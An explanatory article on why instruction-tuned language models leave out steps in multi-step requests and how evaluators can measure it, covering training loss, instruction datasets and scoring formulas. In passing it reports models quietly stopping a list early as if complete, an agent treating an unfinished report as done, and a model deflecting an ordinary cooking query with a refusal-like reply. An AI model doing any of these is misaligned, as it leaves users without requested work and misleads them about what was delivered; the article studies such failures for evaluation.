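# Why instruction-tuned language models skip steps in multi-step queries, and how to measure it

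## Instruction tuning and the multi-step query

A multi-step query is a single message that asks a language model to do two or more tasks, for example "translate this article, summarise it, then suggest a title". Models sometimes return a partial completion, an answer that leaves out some of the tasks, such as a translation and a summary but no title. Hu, Chen and Ponti (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with Sequential Instructions*, reported the problem in openly available models, including models tuned on public training sets whose examples mostly ask for one thing at a time. Those examples might matter because of how a model learns to answer requests and when to stop.

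### From predicting text to answering requests

A language model assigns probabilities to text, which it processes as tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers first train it on a very large body of text to predict each token from the ones before it, which produces a base model. A base model continues the text it is given, and the continuation may not be an answer. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Give me a recipe for tiramisu". The continuation "Give me a recipe for cake" is plausible if the text comes from a list of requests, but it doesn't provide the recipe. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) gave instructions to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, and got mostly irrelevant, repetitive text that continued after it should have stopped.

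Instruction tuning is further training of a base model on pairs of instructions and good responses. Write $x^{(j)}$ for the instruction in pair number $j$ and $y^{(j)}$ for its response. With $N$ pairs, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log p_\theta\big(y^{(j)} \mid x^{(j)}\big)$$

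This is the average negative log-likelihood of the response given the instruction. It falls as the model gives more probability to the responses in the training set. Since the model produces one token at a time, the loss for a single pair, with instruction $x$ and response tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, splits into one term per token:

$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

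The last token, $y_T$, is a special marker for the end of the response. When a tuned model produces it in use, the software stops generating.

*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) gives a typical single-task example. The instruction is "Please translate this sentence to French: 'The dog runs.'" and the response is "Le chien court." If each word is one token, the full stop is another, and an end marker follows, the loss has five terms. The fifth term is about 2.3 (in natural logarithms) if the model gives the end marker a probability of 0.1 after the full stop, and about 0.1 if the probability is 0.9. After "Le chien", the correct next token is "court", so any probability the model gives to ending there raises the loss. The model therefore learns when to end an answer the same way it learns every other token, by predicting it in the training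 examples, without a separate rule.

This only works if the end marker counts in the loss. Training code often pads short examples to a common length with that same marker, a convention that *VoidPadding* (2026) describes, so code that excludes padding from the loss can exclude the real marker too. *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling* (2025) warns that a model trained this way would never learn when to stop. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave their model a new end-of-turn marker so that it would carry no meaning from the base model's training. Generation can also stop because the answer reaches a length limit. *Beyond Token Alignment* (2026) treats a response that hits the limit without an end marker as truncated, and an evaluator who finds the last step missing should check for this before attributing the omission to the model.

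Stopping in time is a larger part of instruction following than one might think. Hewitt and colleagues took the base model Llama-2-7B and, without further training, combined its predictions with three hand-written rules. One rule slowly raised the probability of the end marker as the answer grew, another penalised repeated tokens, and the third shifted the probabilities of 15 fixed words. A second model compared the answers with those of an instruction-tuned Llama-2-7B. The plain base model won 2.4% of the comparisons, and the version with rules won 24.4%. Removing the end-marker rule lowered the win rate to 10.4%, a bigger drop than removing either of the other rules caused.

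### Where the public examples came from

FLAN-style sets are built from older datasets, which language-processing researchers had made over decades for single problems such as translation, sentiment classification or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Wei and colleagues took 62 of these datasets and wrote ten templates for each, phrasing the problem as a request in plain English. Up to three of the ten turned the problem around, for instance by asking for a film review with a given sentiment. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) describes a set that merged that work with other converted sets and grew to 1,836 tasks and about 15 million examples. It also added examples whose responses include worked reasoning. Converted examples take their shape from the source dataset. A translation dataset, for instance, stores one translation per sentence, so a template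 wrapped around it yields one request and one answer.

Alpaca instead used Self-Instruct, a method in which a language model writes the training data. Wang and colleagues started with a pool of 175 tasks that they and their labmates wrote. In each round, their program drew eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by the model, and gave them to GPT-3 as examples for writing new ones. The model then produced an input, where the task needed one, and an output. A filter removed new instructions whose wording overlapped too much with existing ones and added the rest to the pool. The process produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 instances of them, with outputs averaging 18.9 words. When one of the researchers checked 200 instances, 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 54% of the instances were correct in instruction, input and output.

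Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, simplified the recipe and switched to a stronger OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. They generated 52,000 examples from the same 175 seed tasks for under $500, and tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on them. Alpaca's answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's, which they attributed to text-davinci-003's short outputs. This matters here because a tuned model can learn how long to make its answers from its training examples.

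Public instruction-tuning sets have changed a good deal since Alpaca. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family, describes a set that combines real prompts from WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations between users and ChatGPT, with new prompts for instruction following and tool use. In this set, answers from GPT-4.1 replace older ones from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that the tuning data contain 2.1 million examples, of which 302,406 come from WildChat and 136,833 train precise instruction following. Because a real user can put three requests in one message, Alpaca's description of "one task per example" may not fit these newer sets, and only a count would show whether it does.

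Instruction tuning is only one part of a current model's training. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lists three stages after the base model: tuning on long reasoning traces, then instruction tuning on answers without such traces, then preference training. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes preference training as a process in which a person or a model picks the better of two responses to the same instruction, and the model being trained learns from those choices. This stage could correct some of the step-skipping that remains after instruction tuning if the people or models consistently choose complete answers, but it could make the skipping worse if they miss omissions such as a missing title.

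### Steps, and what is not a step

Hu, Yu and colleagues (2025) call a multi-step query a sequential instruction in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with Sequential Instructions*, the published version of the 2024 work. In their notation, the symbol $\oplus$ joins two texts, so a query with tasks $i_1$ and $i_2$ is $i_1 \oplus i_2$, and each further task adds another term. The response likewise has one part for each task.

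A step is one task in the query that calls for its own visible output. "Read the article carefully" is not a step, because it produces nothing a reader could look for in the answer. Hu and colleagues applied the same test when they had a model write new multi-step queries. Their prompt ruled out additions such as "reading" or "understanding" the original text and required each added instruction to have its own explicit response.

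A constraint, unlike a step, is a requirement on the form or content of an output, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers* (2024) uses simple constraints on a response's format that a Python function can check. "Summarise the article in French" has one step and one constraint. "Summarise the article, then translate the summary into French" has two steps, so an answer that gives only the French text leaves one out. The literature uses these terms loosely. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) tests models on up to ten "instructions" at once, but these are mostly requirements on a single text, and a model could meet all ten without producing a second output.

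A conversation can hold the same tasks as a multi-step query and still test something else. Hu and colleagues draw the line in formulas. Leaving out any input text, a two-step query produces the whole response in one go:

$$\hat{y}_1 \oplus \hat{y}_2 \sim p(y \mid i_1 \oplus i_2)$$

In a conversation the user sends $i_1$, gets an answer $\hat{y}_1$, and only then sends $i_2$:

$$\hat{y}_1 \sim p(y \mid i_1), \qquad \hat{y}_2 \sim p(y \mid i_1, \hat{y}_1, i_2)$$

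When the tasks arrive in separate messages, the model should end its answer after the first task, because the second message will prompt it to answer the next. In a multi-step query no second message follows, so if the model produces an end marker after $\hat{y}_1$, the second task goes unanswered. Users often spread their requests over several messages. About 41% of the conversations in *WildChat* (2024) have more than one turn, and *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) classes 40.4% of the user messages in its conversation data as new requests that come after the opening one. A model's training data can therefore include many conversations with several tasks but few single messages with several tasks.

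Finally, requested steps are different from reasoning that the model chooses to do. A model asked for the answer to a word problem may first write out four lines of arithmetic. Those lines are steps in the everyday sense, but the user did not request them, so an answer that gives the right number without them has omitted nothing. For an evaluator, the more important case is a requested step that appears only in the model's reasoning. Many current models reason at length before they answer, and a requested translation that appears only in that reasoning, where the user may never see it, does not count as done.

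Some steps in multi-step queries need the result of the step before, while others can be done in any order. In *Multi-Task Inference*, Son, Baek and colleagues (2024) built a test with both kinds, but used "multi-step" only for the dependent kind and called the other "multi-part". The wider sense of "multi-step" covers both.

### One query, three answers

Take this message, which is invented: "Translate the customer's comment into English, say whether it is positive or negative, and write a one-sentence reply." The comment is "Le colis est arrivé avec deux jours de retard." The query has three steps, plus one constraint, the length of the reply. Three possible answers look like this:

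| Answer | Translation | Positive or negative | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | The parcel arrived two days late. | Negative | We are sorry for the delay and will refund your postage. |
| Partial | The parcel arrived two days late. | Negative | (nothing) |
| All attempted, one wrong | The parcel arrived two days early. | Negative | We are sorry for the delay and will refund your postage. |

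Everything in the partial answer is correct, so a reader who has forgotten the exact request might not notice that anything is missing. The answer in the bottom row attempts every step, but it translates "retard", which means lateness, as the opposite. Scoring only whether the model attempted every step would pass that answer and fail the partial one, while scoring whether the translations are correct would do the reverse.

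The bottom row also shows why it is hard to tell whether one step depends on another. The verdict and the reply are right although the translation is wrong, so the model seems to have worked from the French each time. If it had used its own translation, it would probably have said "positive" and thanked the customer, making all three outputs wrong.

### The data explanation is a hypothesis

A model that can translate, classify and write replies may still stop after two of the three when a query asks for all of them. Hu and colleagues favour the explanation that popular instruction sets lack queries with several tasks, so models tuned on them handle such queries badly. They introduce this with the words "we speculate", and a stronger claim would not be justified at this stage of the argument.

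The loss suggests one way instruction tuning could cause models to skip steps. If nearly every training example completes one task and then ends, the model is strongly trained to give the end marker a high probability once a task looks finished. In a multi-step query, a task looks finished after the first step, when it is too early to end. But the model also conditions on the instruction, which names further tasks. The formula cannot determine whether the tendency to end outweighs the rest of the instruction, so this has to be tested by experiment.

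Hu and colleagues looked through the 175 seed tasks behind Alpaca and noticed no sequential instructions. They inferred that the 52,000 generated examples probably lack them as well. This is a sensible guess, since the generating model used the seeds as its pattern, but it is not based on a count of the 52,000 examples. Hu and colleagues also suggest that such requests are rare in the text used to train base models. If so, part of the problem could exist before instruction tuning.

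A gap in the tuning data may not always cause a gap in behaviour. Hewitt and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B on nothing but 571 poems, each paired with a request for a poem of that title. The model still answered other requests in ordinary prose, and it won 22.9% of comparisons against a properly instruction-tuned version, compared with 2.4% for the base model. But a model tuned on chess games replied to almost everything with chess games. Models therefore often generalise well beyond their examples, but not always, and these results don't show whether they do so when one message contains several tasks.

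The closest parallel to multi-step queries is probably multi-turn conversation. Zhou and colleagues tuned a model on 1,000 single exchanges and found that it could hold a coherent conversation over several turns. Adding 30 dialogue examples made it much better at this. If multi-step queries work the same way, a model tuned on single tasks should manage some of them, fail on others, and improve once it is trained on multi-step examples. Hu and colleagues later tested the last prediction by rewriting single-task training examples as multi-step ones.

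## A two-step test that shows the failure

The easiest way to detect a skipped step is to ask the model for a step it can hardly get wrong. Hu and colleagues took 100 questions from CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions in English, and asked each model to repeat the question and then answer it. They read the replies and counted how many repeated the question, how many gave an answer, and how many did both. Wrong answers also counted as answers.

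An invented question in the same style is "Where would you keep milk cold?", with a shelf, a fridge, an oven, a garden and a drawer as the options. A complete reply copies the question and then gives an option. A reply of only "a fridge" skips the repetition, and a reply that only copies the question skips the answer. A reply that copies the question and then picks the drawer is wrong, but it still attempts both steps.

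Copying takes no knowledge, so a missing repetition is hard to attribute to a lack of ability. But hardly anyone wants their question repeated back to them. Hu and colleagues call repetition a dummy task, and they exclude it as an added step in their prompt for writing multi-step training examples. A model may well have learned in training that good answers don't start by copying the question. If so, a missing repetition is less worrying than a missing translation that the user meant to read.

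### The counts

The published version of the test covers five base models and two models tuned on Alpaca. The Mistral and Mixtral models come from Mistral AI, and the Llama models come from Meta. In the table, the "Repeated", "Answered" and "Both" columns show the human counts, and the other columns are calculated from those by subtraction. For example, 64 replies from the Alpaca-tuned Mistral-7B repeated the question and 45 did both steps, so 19 repeated the question without answering it. The test has 100 questions, so each reply is one percentage point.

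| Model | Repeated | Answered | Both | Only repeated | Only answered | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 94 | 11 | 6 | 88 | 5 | 1 |
| Mixtral-8×7B, base | 85 | 30 | 16 | 69 | 14 | 1 |
| Llama-2-13B, base | 10 | 51 | 6 | 4 | 45 | 45 |
| Llama-2-70B, base | 54 | 44 | 21 | 33 | 23 | 23 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 41 | 20 | 7 | 34 | 13 | 46 |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca-tuned | 64 | 56 | 45 | 19 | 11 | 25 |
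| Llama-3-8B, Alpaca-tuned | 33 | 69 | 27 | 6 | 42 | 25 |

The "Both" column gives the all-steps rate, the share of replies that attempt every step, which Hu and colleagues call the following rate. No model in the table reaches 50%, but models of this size can do the task. After training on multi-step examples, the same two base models did both steps in 84% and 95% of replies.

A simple check catches some mistakes in counts like these. Write $R$ for the percentage of replies that repeat, $A$ for the percentage that answer and $B$ for the percentage that do both. The percentage that do neither is then

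$$100 - (R + A - B)$$

A negative result would mean at least one count is wrong. Every row in the table passes, and an evaluator can run the same check on new counts in a few seconds.

### Which step goes missing

The base models share no common pattern. Mistral-7B repeated the question almost every time and seldom answered it, while Llama-2-13B did the opposite. A base model is fairly likely to continue a text by copying it, whether or not it is asked to, so Mistral's 94 repetitions probably don't show that it was following the instruction.

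Alpaca tuning made both models repeat less often and answer far more often. Mistral-7B went from 94 repetitions to 64 and from 11 answers to 56. Llama-3-8B went from 41 repetitions to 33 and from 20 answers to 69. The all-steps rate rose despite the drop in repetition because of the large increase in answers.

The simplest account of how single-task training causes omissions doesn't fit these counts well. In that account, the model finishes one task and then produces the end marker because its training examples ended there. If that were the main cause, most partial replies would contain the repetition and lack the answer. This is true of 19 of the 30 partial replies from the Alpaca-tuned Mistral-7B, but only 6 of the 48 from the Alpaca-tuned Llama-3-8B. The other 42 went straight to the answer, and stopping too early can't explain why a model skips the first step.

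The training data could still be responsible in another way. About 40% of the examples in cleaned Alpaca come with a separate input, such as a text to classify. Hu and colleagues had to add a copy of the input to these responses to build training examples for the repetition task, which suggests that the original responses mostly gave only the result. A model tuned on them may learn to go straight from input to result. The 100 replies fit that idea but don't test it, because the two tuned models differ from each other and no model in the comparison was trained on single-task examples that restate their inputs.

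Questions may also be especially likely to make models skip a step. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions*, gave six models from 2023 and 2024 a single task, such as translation or proofreading, and a text that itself looked like a request. When the text was a story summary followed by a question about it, OpenAI's GPT-4o translated it as asked in 7% of cases and never succeeded in rewriting it, proofreading it or changing its style. Hwang and colleagues checked the failures by hand and found that most were attempts to answer the question. In another example, GPT-4o was asked to put a short multiple-choice problem into a casual tone, and its whole reply was "A. The old-timer".

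The effect depends heavily on the text. GPT-4o translated 96% of mathematics problems as requested, but 72% of multiple-choice science questions, which are the closest match to CommonsenseQA. These queries also had only one step, translation, whereas the repeat-and-answer test does ask the model to answer the question. Still, if a question can distract a model from its only task, it could plausibly also make a model skip the first of two.

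A quarter of the replies from each Alpaca-tuned model contain neither step. For Mistral-7B, the share was 1 in 100 before tuning. The counts don't show what these replies did contain, and a badly formatted prompt could produce the same result, so anyone who repeats the test should read such replies before treating them as skipped steps.

### Are models tuned on public sets worse?

Tuning on Alpaca raised the all-steps rate from 6% to 45% for Mistral-7B and from 7% to 27% for Llama-3-8B. Both tuned models also beat every base model in the table, including Llama-2-70B, which scored 21% with almost nine times as many parameters as Llama-3-8B. These results make it misleading for Hu and colleagues to write that models often failed to follow the whole list, "particularly for models fine-tuned on public datasets like Alpaca".

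The sentence makes more sense as a comparison with chat models whose makers tuned them on private data. The preprint has such a comparison. In it, Hu and colleagues ran the test on four of Meta's own chat models as well:

| Chat model tuned by Meta | Repeated | Answered | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 30 | 81 | 30 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 42 | 89 | 42 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 89 | 97 | 89 |
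| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 98 | 98 | 97 |

Llama-3-8B gives the clearest comparison because three versions of it were tested. The base model did both steps in 7% of replies, the Alpaca-tuned version in 27%, and Meta's own instruction-tuned version in 97%. This is strong evidence that a small model from 2024 could pass the test, but that tuning on Alpaca was not enough. It also means the test is too easy to separate stronger models, so it is now mostly useful for reproducing the failure in models that an evaluator has tuned on a public dataset.

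The contrast doesn't show that private data fixes the problem, though. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat both scored below the Alpaca-tuned Mistral-7B, and all their partial replies gave the answer but left out the repetition. Meta's tuning also differs from Alpaca in much more than the number of tasks per example; for instance, it includes preference training. The published paper omits all four chat models but keeps the sentence about public datasets, so its readers see the claim without the comparison that gave it some support.

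The published counts support a narrower claim than the sentence about public datasets makes. Alpaca tuning taught these two models to answer questions, but more than half of their replies to a two-step query were still incomplete.

### The wording of the request

A single run with a single prompt gives only a rough idea of how often a model skips a step. Hu and colleagues report the all-steps rate of the Alpaca-tuned Mistral-7B on 100 CommonsenseQA questions as 45% in their main table, but as 30% in an experiment with the prompt "First repeat the input, then answer". When the prompt asked for a paraphrase instead of the repetition, the rate was 35%. A different draw of 100 questions or a difference in the prompt could explain some of the gap between 30% and 45%, but the paper gives no way to tell how much each contributed.

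The position of the instruction can greatly affect whether a model follows it. Hwang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-70B to translate requests for computer code, which a model might carry out instead of translating. The model followed the instruction 82% of the time when it came before the text and 8% of the time when it came after. Moving the instruction after the text also lowered the rate from 92% to 72% for mathematics problems, but the rate stayed at 44% for a set of multiple-choice questions about social bias.

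Even when Hwang and colleagues warned Llama-3.1-70B to treat any question in the text as text and not to solve it, the model translated only 13% of the story passages that ended in a question. Evaluators should therefore write each multi-step query in several ways, vary where the instructions appear, and keep separate counts for each version. An average over all versions could hide the fact that a model always performs only one step, and that the step it performs varies between versions.

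### Accuracy can hide a missing step

Most benchmarks score only the final answer, so a model that skips an earlier step still passes if its answer is right. The clearest example of this in the work of Hu and colleagues comes from XQuAD, a reading test in which each question is paired with a passage that contains the answer. They tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on a multilingual version of Alpaca, then gave the models XQuAD questions in ten languages other than English. Each prompt began "First translate the input into English, then", so a complete reply needed both a translation and an answer.

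| Alpaca-tuned model | Languages | Correct final answer | Both steps attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | average of ten | 38.5% | 5.4% |
| Mistral-7B | average of ten | 24.8% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | Spanish | 49.7% | 8% |
| Mistral-7B | Spanish | 46.3% | 48% |

Llama-3-8B is clearly more accurate than Mistral-7B but much worse at completing both steps. In Spanish, Mistral-7B did both steps six times as often even though the two models were nearly equal in accuracy, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

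The averages also give a minimum for how many correct answers came without the translation step. Even if every reply with both steps had a correct answer, those replies would account for only 5.4 of Llama-3-8B's 38.5 points. The other 33.1 points, about 86% of its correct answers, would still come from replies that didn't count as having a translation.

A program judged completion by how much the reply overlapped with a known English text. A poor translation could have failed that check, so the true all-steps rate may be somewhat higher than 5.4%, but it would have to be several times higher to change the conclusion.

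Whether the omission matters depends on why the user asked. In this experiment, Hu and colleagues requested the translation to see whether working through English would help the model answer. A user who only needs the answer loses nothing if the model skips the translation, but one who planned to publish the translation loses half of what they asked for, even though the accuracy score is the same in both cases.

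Accuracy does fall when the model skips the scored step. The Alpaca-tuned Mistral-7B got 61% of CommonsenseQA questions right when it received only the question. When the prompt told it to repeat the question first, accuracy fell to 20%, the rate expected from random guessing among five options. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model answered every question badly or answered a few well and left the rest blank. These failures need different fixes, and distinguishing them requires a separate count of which steps appear in the replies.

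### What an omission looks like

A missing step is easy to spot in the repeat-and-answer test because the reply either contains a copy of the question or doesn't. In longer queries, an omission can look like something else, such as a polite request for more information. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a user who wants nicer handwriting asks the model to write a paragraph about its day and then, based on that paragraph, to name one or two things it dislikes about its handwriting. Mistral-7B, after ordinary instruction tuning, replied that it saw no paragraph and asked the user to provide the one it had been told to write.

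The model may have treated the last instruction as a separate task, though this is a guess from one reply. An instruction that mentions "that paragraph" normally comes with a paragraph, at least in single-task training data, but this message didn't contain one. The query is also confusing, since a language model has no handwriting and the user may have meant their own. The version of Mistral-7B trained on multi-step examples attempted every step. It wrote the paragraph, then produced false complaints about itself, saying that its handwriting was too small and that it wrote slowly.

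A model is sometimes right to ask for missing material. If a user writes "summarise the attached article and suggest a title" and attaches nothing, the model should say the article is missing. Before counting such a reply as an omission, an evaluator has to check whether the query supplied the material or told the model to produce it.

Another of their examples shows that one awkward request can lead a model to leave the rest of a query unanswered. The user asks which cuisines the model knows best, whether it has cooked with sesame seeds, whether sesame seeds alone are enough for tahini, how to make tahini, where to buy the ingredients and how to make falafel. After ordinary tuning, Llama-3-8B replied that it was a language model without personal experience and offered to help with "something specific". This loosely answers the two personal questions but none of the other four, which any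 model of that size could have attempted. A grader who reads only the opening lines might classify the response as a refusal, although the query gave the model no reason to refuse.

Omissions are harder to notice in lists and long answers. In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, Ma and Liu (2025) gave GPT-4o and a reasoning model from DeepSeek a few demanding prompts. When asked to explain several topics in quantum physics, GPT-4o covered superposition and the double-slit experiment but left out Bell inequalities, which the prompt had named. It gave five challenges in AI alignment when asked for at least eight. An essay that was supposed to be 1,000 words long was only 326.

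Of these, only the quantum prompt comes close to a multi-step query, because each topic needs its own explanation. The number of items in a list and the length of an essay are constraints on a single output, so counting such cases as skipped steps would be a mistake. Ma and Liu's results illustrate the forms an omission can take, but they report too few replies to show much about how often each occurs.

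One of their comparisons is still useful. They ran the prompts again with an added instruction to be as exhaustive as possible and a setting that makes word choice more random. This time GPT-4o wrote a 988-word essay, so it could produce the length it had previously failed to reach. The list of alignment challenges got slightly shorter, from 299 words to 269. In the original run, GPT-4o had ended that list after the fifth item without indicating that it was stopping early, so a reader who didn't count the items would probably have thought it was complete.

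## Scoring an answer that does some of the steps

To score a partial answer, an evaluator needs two yes-or-no marks for each requested step. The first, $a_{ij}$, is 1 if answer $i$ attempts step $j$ and 0 if it leaves the step out. The second, $c_{ij}$, is 1 if answer $i$ gets step $j$ right and 0 if the step is wrong or missing. An answer can't get a step right without attempting it, so $c_{ij}$ is never greater than $a_{ij}$. With $c_{ij}$ alone, an evaluator couldn't tell a wrong step from a skipped one.

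### One set of answers, two rankings

Suppose a shop gives two models the same query about each of five customer reviews: "Translate this review into English, list its complaints, pick the most serious one and draft a reply to it." The results below are invented. The marks follow the order of the steps, with ✓ for correct, ✗ for attempted but wrong and – for missing.

| Review | Model A | Model B |
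|---|---|---|
| 1 | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✓ – |
| 2 | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✓ – |
| 3 | ✓ ✓ ✗ ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ |
| 4 | ✓ – – – | ✓ ✓ ✗ – |
| 5 | ✓ – – – | ✓ ✓ – ✓ |

With $m$ answers to queries of $n$ steps each, the all-steps rate is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{n} a_{ij}$$

The product is 1 if the answer attempts every step and 0 if it omits any. Averaged over answers, it measures how often users get an attempt at everything they requested. Model A attempts all four steps for reviews 1, 2 and 3, so it scores 60%. Model B does so only for review 3, so it scores 20%.

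Putting $c_{ij}$ in place of $a_{ij}$ gives the all-correct rate, which is how often a user could take the whole answer as it stands:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{n} c_{ij}$$

Model A loses review 3 here, because it picked the wrong complaint.

The step rate is the share of the requested work that appears at all:

$$\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_{ij}$$

The same formula with $c_{ij}$ gives the correct-step rate, the share of requested steps the model got right. Dividing the correct-step rate by the step rate gives the model's accuracy on the steps it attempted. This is 13 out of 14 for Model A and 15 out of 16 for Model B, so the two models are about equally accurate on the steps they attempt and differ mainly in which steps they skip.

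Accuracy at position $j$ is the share of answers that get the $j$-th step right, and it helps to locate a failure within the query:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} c_{ij}$$

Using $a_{ij}$ instead gives the share of answers that attempt the $j$-th step. Both figures are 40% for Model B's reply step, so when it fails that step, it has left out the reply rather than written a bad one.

Depth is the number of correct steps, in order, before the first error:

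$$d_i = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\prod_{j=1}^{k} c_{ij}$$

The inner product stays at 1 until the first wrong or missing step and is 0 from then on, so the sum counts the steps before that point. Depth is useful when each step builds on the last and a user wants to know how far to trust the chain. It is less useful for independent steps. For example, in the repeat-and-answer test, a reply that skips the repetition has a depth of 0 however good its answer is.

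| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All-steps rate | 60% | 20% |
| All-correct rate | 40% | 20% |
| Step rate | 70% | 80% |
| Correct-step rate | 65% | 75% |
| Accuracy at positions 1 to 4 | 100%, 60%, 40%, 60% | 100%, 100%, 60%, 40% |
| Mean depth | 2.4 | 2.8 |

Model A does better on the two scores that treat an answer as a whole, and Model B does better on the step rates and on depth. Which is better depends on what the shop does next. If staff add the missing steps by hand, they would have six to write for Model A and four for Model B. But Model A's missing steps are in two answers and Model B's are in four, so Model A is better for a shop that mainly wants more reviews to need no further work.

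The ranking of real models can also depend on whether whole tasks or subtasks are counted. *EmbodiedExploreGym* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 307 tasks in simulated 3D scenes, such as finding a person, getting information and reporting it to someone else. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra completed 60.3% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude-Sonnet-5.5 completed 58.3%. But Claude-Sonnet-5.5 completed an average of 75.1% of the subtasks in each task, against 70.3% for GPT-6-Astra. Assuming every completed task had all its subtasks done, Claude-Sonnet-5.5 completed an average of about 40% of the subtasks in the tasks it failed, and GPT-6-Astra about 25%. GPT-6-Astra's lead in whole tasks is only six tasks, so the difference in how the two models fail is the more interesting result.

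The choice of score does not always change how models rank. *When Instructions Multiply*, which tests constraints rather than steps, found the same ranking of models whether it scored whole answers or single constraints. It calls these scores prompt-level accuracy and instruction-level accuracy, and they correspond to the all-correct rate and the correct-step rate, respectively. *The SIFo Benchmark* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) uses several of these scores under other names. Because names vary so much between papers, it is safer to compare formulas.

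### Why longer queries score lower

The all-steps rate falls as queries get longer, even if the model is just as reliable on every step. Suppose that a model attempts each step with probability $p$, and that whether it attempts one step has no bearing on whether it attempts another. The probability that it attempts all $n$ steps is then

$$p \times p \times \cdots \times p = p^n$$

At $p = 0.95$, the all-steps rate is 0.90 for two steps, 0.81 for four and 0.60 for ten, while the step rate is 95% in all three cases. To reach an all-steps rate of 95% on ten-step queries, the model would need $p = 0.95^{1/10}$, or about 0.995, which means skipping about one step in 200 instead of one in 20.

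The same calculation works for the all-correct rate if $p$ is the probability of getting a step right. A lower all-steps or all-correct rate on longer queries is therefore not, by itself, evidence that length confuses the model. To show that it does, an evaluator has to find that the step rate also falls, or that the all-steps rate is well below what the step rate would predict.

### Steps don't fail independently

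The formula $p^n$ is a baseline for comparison, and real models fall both above and below it. If we know only that a model attempts each step of a ten-step query 95% of the time, its all-steps rate could be anywhere between 50% and 95%. It would be 95% if all the omissions fell in the same 5% of answers, and 50% if no answer omitted more than one step.

If the two steps in Hu and colleagues' repeat-and-answer task were independent, the share of replies that do both would equal the share that repeat times the share that answer. For the Alpaca-tuned Mistral-7B, 64% times 56% predicts 36%, but 45% of replies did both. For the base version, 94% times 11% predicts 10%, but 6% did both. All six instruction-tuned models in the preprint (the two tuned on Alpaca and Meta's four chat models) did both steps more often than the product predicts, while four of the five base models did so less often. With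 100 replies per model, the smaller gaps could be chance, but the base model Mixtral-8×7B did both in 16% of replies, compared with a predicted 26%.

There are probably two effects. A tuned model sometimes does neither step, perhaps because it misreads the prompt, so the steps tend to fail together. A base model that starts copying text tends to keep copying, so doing the first step makes it less likely to do the second.

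Steps that need each other's results can fail together because an error in one carries into the next. Ji and colleagues had GPT-6-Astra review all 100 failed runs of Google's Gemini-4-Argon, the strongest model in their test. GPT-6-Astra attributed 63% of the failures to an earlier error that Gemini never repaired. In one case from the same benchmark, an agent never obtained the requirements for an inspection, filed a generic report without the structural details, and treated the recipient's acknowledgement as a sign that it had finished.

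A hundred answers to four-step queries give 400 marks, but not 400 independent observations, because marks within the same answer are related. An evaluator who estimates the uncertainty of a step rate by resampling should therefore draw whole answers, since drawing single steps would usually make the result look more certain than it is.

### When a failed step spoils the next

In the invented table, Model A chose the wrong complaint in review 3 and then wrote a good reply to it. The reply is correct when judged alone, but the shop asked for a reply to the most serious complaint and didn't get one. Scoring by dependency counts a step as failed if a step it relies on has failed, so this reply would fail.

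The rule comes from Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, who noted that earlier benchmarks simply averaged their results. Their test, ComplexBench, has 1,150 instructions and attaches yes-or-no questions to each, 5,306 in all. Some instructions ask for several tasks in sequence, and others ask the model to choose a branch, such as answering in English if a painting contains an animal and in Chinese otherwise. Let $r_q$ be 1 if the answer to question $q$ is yes and 0 if it is no, and let $Dep(q)$ be the set of questions that $q$ depends on. The adjusted result is

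$$r'_q = r_q \wedge \bigwedge_{p \in Dep(q)} r_p$$

The symbol $\wedge$ means "and", so $r'_q$ is 1 only if $q$ and everything in $Dep(q)$ passed. The final score is the number of adjusted passes divided by the number of questions in the whole benchmark.

The formula uses the original results $r_p$, not the adjusted ones, so a failure may not carry through a chain of steps. Suppose step 1 fails, steps 2 and 3 pass when judged alone, and each step needs the one before. If $Dep$ lists only the step immediately before, step 2 becomes a failure but step 3 still passes. To carry the failure through to step 3, $Dep$ must list all the earlier steps, or the code must work through the steps in order and use the adjusted results.

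To test whether the rule brought scores closer to human judgement, Wen and colleagues asked people to compare 500 pairs of answers and choose the better one or declare a tie. The automatic scores matched the human judgements on 61.4% of pairs with the dependency rule and 57.4% without it. The improvement of about 20 pairs supports the rule but doesn't show that it is essential. *When Thinking Fails*, a later paper on reasoning models, keeps the rule when it uses ComplexBench.

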